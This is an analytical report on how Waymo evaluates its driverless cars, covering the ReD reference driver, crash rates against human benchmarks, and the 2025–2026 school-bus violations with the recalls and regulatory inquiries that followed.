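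ReD, which Waymo developed with Delft University of Technology and announced in 2026, models more of the driver's thinking. According to Waymo, the modeled driver updates its beliefs as the scene develops, allows for uncertainty about what other people intend, and chooses whether to brake, swerve or do both. It can also slow down before a conflict starts. ReD might therefore show that a careful driver would have given the man on the ladder more room, which NIEON could not have shown because no conflict had begun. ReD runs without human annotators, so Waymo could apply it to thousands of scenes. Other researchers can use its code for non-commercial work.

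A critic trained on ratings learns how people judged the driving. ReD instead produces an alternative drive, and a simulator can check whether it ends in a crash. If ReD stops in time and the planner doesn't, the planner did measurably worse than a careful human, and nobody has to choose a penalty for reacting late. Waymo built ReD from a theory of human behaviour rather than distilling it from the Waymo Foundation Model, so it is less likely to share the Critic's errors.

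ReD can still inherit perception errors from the log. If the log does not show a man on a ladder, ReD will not respond to him. Because ReD is a reference driver for collision avoidance, it also does not assess an illegal turn on an empty street or a car that blocks a junction, though a rated critic could mark down both. It sets a standard only for how a car responds once a situation arises, so a car that constantly got into situations where even ReD would crash could pass every comparison.

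Waymo could use ReD to test its Critic. In simulated conflicts where the Driver crashes and ReD does not, the Critic should nearly always give the Driver a bad score. The share of these crashes that the Critic flags would estimate its recall for one important kind of failure, without human ratings. Waymo has not published such a test.

### Waymo's crash record

The hub covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo shows its 95% intervals only as graphs, but they can be approximated from the numbers of crashes, treating the human benchmark as exact:

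| Crash outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark, same distance | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Chance cannot plausibly explain differences this large. The figures include crashes that were someone else's fault. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it considers the mileage too low for a statistically meaningful comparison, which is consistent with Kalra and Paddock's calculation.

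#### How the human benchmark works

The benchmark uses police-reported crashes and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo weights the human crash rate towards the areas where its cars drive most and adjusts for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the benchmark would be about 696 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and the reduction would still be 74%, compared with 82%.

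The weighting by area matters more, at least in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues calculated human injury-crash rates without it, for whole urban areas between 2021 and 2024. The table adds the same allowance for unreported crashes to their figures:

| City | IIHS human rate per million miles, adjusted | Waymo's human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 2.54 | 2.49 |
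| San Francisco | 1.87 | 6.71 |

The two methods almost agree in Phoenix and Los Angeles but differ by a factor of 3.6 in San Francisco. Waymo's rate there is 0.67, which is 90% below its benchmark but 64% below the adjusted IIHS figure. Waymo has a good argument for its higher benchmark, since its cars mostly drive in dense parts of the region, where people crash more often. The two benchmarks also cover different periods. Still, the San Francisco comparison depends so much on the adjustment for location that outside researchers should check it, and Waymo publishes the data they would need.

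#### An independent count

Teoh and colleagues selected crashes themselves instead of using Waymo's selection. They started with 1,692 federal reports on automated vehicles, removed duplicates and incidents that didn't qualify, and read the descriptions of the remaining 736 crashes. For each one, they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they settled other cases by discussion.

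Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was about 3% higher, but that figure is based on only two crashes.

This strongly supports Waymo's main claim, because it comes from another organisation and uses a different method. The researchers note that their judgements about what people would report are subjective, and that nobody was inside the Waymo car in 31 of the 64 crashes, so fewer people could get hurt. They also note that the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a car can do better than that average and still drive worse than a careful person. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026)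 therefore describes the cars as safer "on a limited scale". According to Quartz (2026), analysts also object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

Both comparisons also leave out some harm. The hub counts a crash only if something touched the Waymo car, so it would exclude one in which a driver swerves around a stopped Waymo and hits a cyclist. The human data exclude such crashes too. Crash rates also wouldn't reveal a repeated violation in which nobody gets hurt, such as illegally passing stopped school buses.

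### How much of this is due to the Critic?

Waymo's crash record reflects its whole operation, including the sensors, the maps, the Driver, the validation layer, the remote assistance staff, and the choice of where to operate. Software also never drives drunk, which would lower the crash rate even if Waymo had no Critic. The crash totals therefore don't show whether the Critic contributed a great deal or almost nothing.

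Comparing earlier and later years doesn't help much either. In the IIHS data, Waymo's crash rate fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 (16 crashes) to 1.18 in 2024 (47 crashes), while the human rate hardly changed. With so few crashes, the fall could be due to chance, and the mix of cities also changed. Waymo has not said when it began using the Critic. The hub combines all software releases, and Waymo argues that splitting the miles would make the results less certain.

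To isolate the Critic's effect, Waymo would have to train two versions of the Driver that differ only in their use of the Critic, with the same starting model, amount of data and computing power. One would use the Critic to select training clips and assign rewards. The other would use simple rules to select clips and a fixed formula to assign rewards. Two further versions, each using the Critic for only one of these jobs, would show which job any benefit comes from. Because results vary between training runs, Waymo would need to train each version several times, as Bronstein and colleagues did in their experiments with the difficulty model.

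Waymo could not use the Critic to evaluate this experiment, because one version was trained to score well on it. Instead, Waymo could count collisions in closed-loop simulation, compare each version with ReD, and have people grade clips without knowing which version was driving.

Road crashes would be the most convincing measure, but they take a long time to accumulate. Let $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ be the crash rates of the two versions. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, each version must drive about

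$m = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)}{(\lambda_1 - \lambda_2)^2}$

miles. Suppose the Critic reduces injury crashes by 20%, from 0.84 to 0.67 per million miles. Each version would then need about 420 million miles. If Waymo divided its 4 million miles a week equally between them, the test would take about four years, and both versions would be out of date long before the end. For serious injuries, a 20% reduction would take about 25 billion miles per version.

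A larger effect would be much easier to detect. If the Critic halved the number of injury crashes, the test would need about 35 million miles per version and take a little over four months. But Waymo could hardly justify carrying passengers in a version it expected to crash twice as often. It could run a road trial only if both versions had passed its safety review and it didn't know which was better.

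In practice, Waymo would have to measure the Critic's contribution mostly through simulation and near misses. The accuracy of the result would depend on how well those measures predict crashes for a driverless car. Waymo could begin to establish this by publishing near-miss counts alongside its crash data.

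## Waymo's school-bus violations

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has extended its stop arm, a hinged stop sign on the driver's side. The bus also flashes red lights while children get on or off. During 2025 and early 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin. None of the reported violations ended in a collision, but they are the best public test of Waymo's outer learning loop, because a school district and two federal agencies recorded what the cars did before and after the company tried to fix the problem.

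### From a video in Atlanta to 19 violations in Austin

In September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street to the right of a stopped school bus. It crossed in front of the bus, close to children getting off, then turned left and drove away past the stop arm on the bus's other side. Video of this reached the news, and the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

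All 519 of the Austin school district's buses carry cameras, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Software picks out likely violations, staff at the contractor BusPatrol discard the doubtful ones, and the district's police decide whether to mail a citation to the vehicle's owner, as assistant police chief Travis Pickford explains in Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. No bus driver had reported a Waymo car. The police noticed the pattern of violations only when they reviewed their footage after the Atlanta case, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. They found 19 violations by Waymo cars between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November.

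By mid-December 2025, Atlanta's schools had counted at least six school-bus violations by Waymo cars, according to Axios' *Waymo cars passed Atlanta school buses at least 6 times* (2025). By January 2026, they had counted nine since May 2025, according to Education Week (2026).

Waymo has publicly described only one event that it found itself. On 22 September, a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo found the event through its field monitoring and received no citation for it.

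### Why the cars moved off

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) includes that event and explains the fault. Waymo's cars have features that stop them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the Driver predicts other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly register that it was blocking the bus and move off to clear the path.

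The older features caused this behaviour only after the new predictions gave them a wrong input. Engineers call this a regression, a change that breaks something that used to work. In *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses*, The Verge suggests that Waymo's push for more assertive driving may have contributed. The recall report is consistent with that, though it describes a narrower fault.

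The fault explains only some of the violations. Waymo linked it to 12 citations, all between 25 September and 14 November, but Austin had recorded 19 violations by 14 November, and Waymo has not publicly explained the other seven. Kris Hafezizadeh, the Austin school district's transport director, told School Transportation News that some cars did not stop at all before reaching the bus, which sounds different from stopping and then leaving too early. Atlanta's count starts three months before the August release.

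### One update and a session with parked buses

On 30 October, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to issue a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal release schedule. The update reached the cars in stages between 5 and 17 November. With it, the Driver no longer prioritized clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus.

Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November, and the district took the letter as an assurance that the updates were already in place. Five more violations followed. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025) describes one in which a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. In it, the district's lawyers demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. The five violations are weak evidence that the updates didn't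 work, because some or all of the cars may not have received them yet.

Four days later, Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had stopped operating at those times and whether it planned a recall (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused to stop, but on 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The recall added no software and formally reported the November update, which every car already had, though news reports often mention the two as if they were separate fixes.

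In early December, the district lent Waymo its car park and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars, and the tests took four hours. Waymo told Fox 7 Austin that it had collected data on "various light patterns and conditions". It has not said whether or when software based on that data reached the fleet.

| Period | State of the fix | Violations in Austin |
|---|---|---|
| 19 August to 5 November 2025 | None | 14 |
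| 5 to 17 November 2025 | Update reaching cars in stages | 5 |
| 18 November 2025 to 25 March 2026 | Update on every car | 7 |
| 26 March to early November 2026 | Further changes, not described in public | No citations, according to Waymo |

Three of the seven violations happened in December, two in January and one on 25 March, and news reports give no date for the other. If holidays took up about four weeks of that period, the rate fell by about two-thirds, from three violations every two weeks to about one every two school weeks. That drop is too large to plausibly be due to chance. If violations had continued at the lower rate after March, Austin would have recorded about ten more by November, so a count of zero would be another real improvement.

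#### The wrong answer from Michigan

The update could not have fixed the cause of the violation on 12 January. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, used video to reconstruct the violation in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus on East Oltorf Street. It sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

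In this case, the Driver behaved correctly until it received bad advice. The question also suggests that it could not detect with confidence whether the lights were flashing, which would explain why Waymo had been collecting light patterns a month earlier. Neither Waymo nor the NTSB has said how many of the other violations involved remote staff.

#### The query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a completed recall worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA says that most of the incidents it had identified took place after Waymo finished installing the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the totals are confidential.

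If NHTSA counted all 19 of Austin's early violations, at least 20 others must have followed the update to make up a majority. Public reports from Austin account for about seven, so the rest would have to come from other cities or from Waymo's own records. But NHTSA may have counted differently, since its summary lists only eight citations from Austin. The period after the update is much longer than the school term before it, so a majority of incidents after the update does not mean that they became more frequent.

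As of early December 2026, neither agency had published a conclusion about why the later violations happened.

### Where did the learning loop fail?

Waymo noticed at least part of the problem. In October its engineers were analysing an increase in how often its cars passed buses with the stop arm out, so they must have been counting these events. How they counted them is unknown. Waymo's recall report does not mention the Critic, and the company has not said whether the Critic flagged any of the violations. It also has not said how many of the 19 violations in Austin it had found before the citations arrived, or whether the analysis began before NHTSA contacted it.

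Pickford told The Texas Tribune (2026) that Waymo knew about the violations because it paid every ticket on time. The payments prove that somebody at Waymo received the tickets, but not that an engineer did. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (December 2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how it first learned of each incident and, for those it found itself, which internal process found them. The answers would show how well Waymo's monitoring worked, and possibly whether the Critic contributed.

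The Critic could also have evaluated these drives and rated them as good. The cars moved off because the software treated blocking a bus as the more serious fault, and a critic built from the same foundation model might make the same mistake. Simpler scores would not have helped. None of EPDMS's nine checks covers a stop arm, and Waymo's 2022 difficulty model would have counted most such drives as successes because the car hit nobody.

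People at Waymo eventually judged the behaviour to be bad. The committee approved the hotfix 38 days after the 22 September event, though engineers recognised only later that this event was the first of its kind. Thirty-eight days is a long time for a fault that recurred more than once a week in one city, but waiting for crashes would have taken much longer.

It is impossible to tell whether Waymo produced useful training examples, because the recall report describes how the new software behaves, not how engineers changed it. They may have retrained the Driver on corrected versions of the violations, or changed a priority in the code. The session in the car park suggests Waymo wanted more recordings of bus lights than its fleet had supplied. Four hours with seven parked buses can provide clear views of the lights, but not the glare, traffic and obstructed views of a real street.

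The evidence of failure is clearest for verification. Waymo released the August software with the fault in it, possibly in part because recent logs from the summer holidays would have contained few school buses. Cars then kept passing school buses even after the hotfix had undergone what Waymo calls "successful validation".

Waymo has not said whether any later violation had the same cause, so the hotfix may have completely fixed the fault it was meant for. If it did, the tests were too narrow, because they would have shown that a car stays put when the software wrongly registers it as an obstruction, but not that it stays put for every stopped school bus. Simulating the Driver alone would also have missed the violation of 12 January, because a person made the mistake. To catch that kind of failure, Waymo would have to test its remote staff too, for example by sending them recorded scenes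 with known answers.

### What a camera on the bus adds

A camera on a school bus doesn't share the errors of Waymo's software. The Driver and the Critic both have to work out from sensor data whether a vehicle is a school bus and whether its stop arm is out. The bus's own equipment extends the arm, so a camera linked to that equipment can record every car that passes while the arm is out.

These cameras detect only one kind of violation, and only on buses that carry them, in places where somebody reviews the footage. The district had recordings from August but recognised the pattern only after the Atlanta video. The event on 22 September shows that Waymo's monitoring can find violations that never lead to a citation.

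Two detectors that work independently can also be used to estimate how much each one misses. Biologists use this method to count fish. If the cameras find $n_1$ violations, the Critic finds $n_2$ among the same buses, and $m$ appear on both lists, the total is roughly

$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$

For example, if the cameras found 20 violations, the Critic found 30, and 15 were on both lists, the Critic's recall would be $15/20$, or 75%. The total would be about 40, including five on neither list. This estimate of the total is too low if both detectors tend to miss the same events, such as those in heavy rain.

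Waymo could do this check now, because it has the dates and places of the Austin citations and presumably the logs. It could run the version of the Critic it used in autumn 2025 on those drives and publish how many the model flagged. The sample would be small, but the result would be the first public figure for the Critic's recall on any kind of event.

### Why the crash record looks good anyway

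Passing a stopped school bus is dangerous because a child may step out from behind it, but on most occasions no child does. American drivers illegally pass school buses an estimated 42 million times a year, according to Education Week. Other vehicles struck and killed 36 children near school buses between 2014 and 2023, NHTSA told Fox 7 Austin, or 3.6 a year. Even if every one of those deaths involved an illegal pass, that is one death in

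$\frac{42{,}000{,}000}{3.6} \approx 11.7 \text{ million passes}$

At that rate, Austin's 26 violations would have had about a 1 in 450,000 chance of killing a child. Injuries are more common than deaths, but even if one pass in 1,000 injured somebody, the 26 violations would add an expected 0.026 injury crashes to the roughly 183 on Waymo's safety page. Even if a car passed every stopped bus it met, the totals would barely change, for the same reason that a rare failure barely changes the average loss in training.

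The lack of collisions is weak evidence that the passes were safe. By the $3/n$ rule, 26 passes without a collision show only that the collision risk is probably below about 12% per pass.

Other people's precautions can also keep the number of crashes down. Axios reported that Atlanta's schools told bus drivers not to open their doors until nearby Waymo cars had come to a complete stop. This protects children, but it also means a low number of injuries is partly due to the bus drivers' care.

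### Waymo's case for staying on the road

Waymo says that its cars kept their full ability to detect and avoid pedestrians while passing the buses, and that they have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers. It also claims that the November update made its cars drive better than people around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

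The scene on East Oltorf Street supports the comparison with human drivers. Five of the six vehicles that passed that bus had human drivers, and four of those went by while the Waymo car waited. Austin's police had issued over 7,000 citations to all drivers when Waymo's total was 24. The pause the district wanted would have taken Waymo's cars off the road for eight hours of every school day. Many of their passengers would have travelled with human drivers instead, who injure pedestrians more often according to Waymo's figures. On this argument, the pause could have made Austin's streets slightly more dangerous overall.

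Outsiders would need to know how often Waymo's cars encountered stopped school buses to check the claim about them. Seven violations in 700 encounters would be a rate of 1%, while seven in 70,000 would be 0.01%. NHTSA has asked Waymo for the number of encounters, but the public has neither that number nor a comparable violation rate for human drivers.

Pickford instead compares Waymo with individual people. About 98% of those cited in the first semester did not get a second citation, while Waymo got more than 20. This is somewhat unfair to Waymo, whose many cars meet far more buses than any one person does. But all those cars run the same software, and Waymo presents the whole fleet's ability to learn from one car's mistake as an advantage of its system. By that standard, the repeated violations matter more than their share of the total.

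Waymo could also have taken precautions without suspending service. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, who researches the safety of automated vehicles, notes that the company could have put safety drivers in the cars. Waymo did restrict service over a different fault in 2026. After 13 incidents in freeway construction zones in April and May, it took nearly 4,000 cars off freeways until it could update their software (Curry, 2026, *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*). Waymo had reasons to treat the two cases differently, because higher speeds make freeway crashes more severe and cars can avoid freeways more easily than they can avoid school buses, but it has not published the standard it used to decide.

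### Floods, railway crossings and emergency scenes

Several other 2026 reports involve situations where a car has to abandon its normal driving. In May, Waymo recalled its software because cars on faster roads might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop (Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026)). This problem resembles the school-bus fault, although the causes may be unrelated. Waymo limited service in bad weather while it worked on a permanent fix.

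The NTSB was also reviewing cases in Austin in which Waymo cars drove past lowered railway barriers and went the wrong way on a university campus, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*. Austin police reported that self-driving cars had trouble following officers' hand signals, and one car blocked an ambulance on its way to a shooting, according to The Texas Tribune.

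These cases make it likely that the difficulty extends beyond school buses. They don't show how often Waymo's cars fail in such situations, or whether people would do better, because reporters hear about the cars that block an ambulance but not about the ones that pull over. Most of these cases also became known only because someone else was there to notice. If a car drives through a flooded road at night undamaged and nobody sees it, the only record may be the log that Waymo's Critic reviews.
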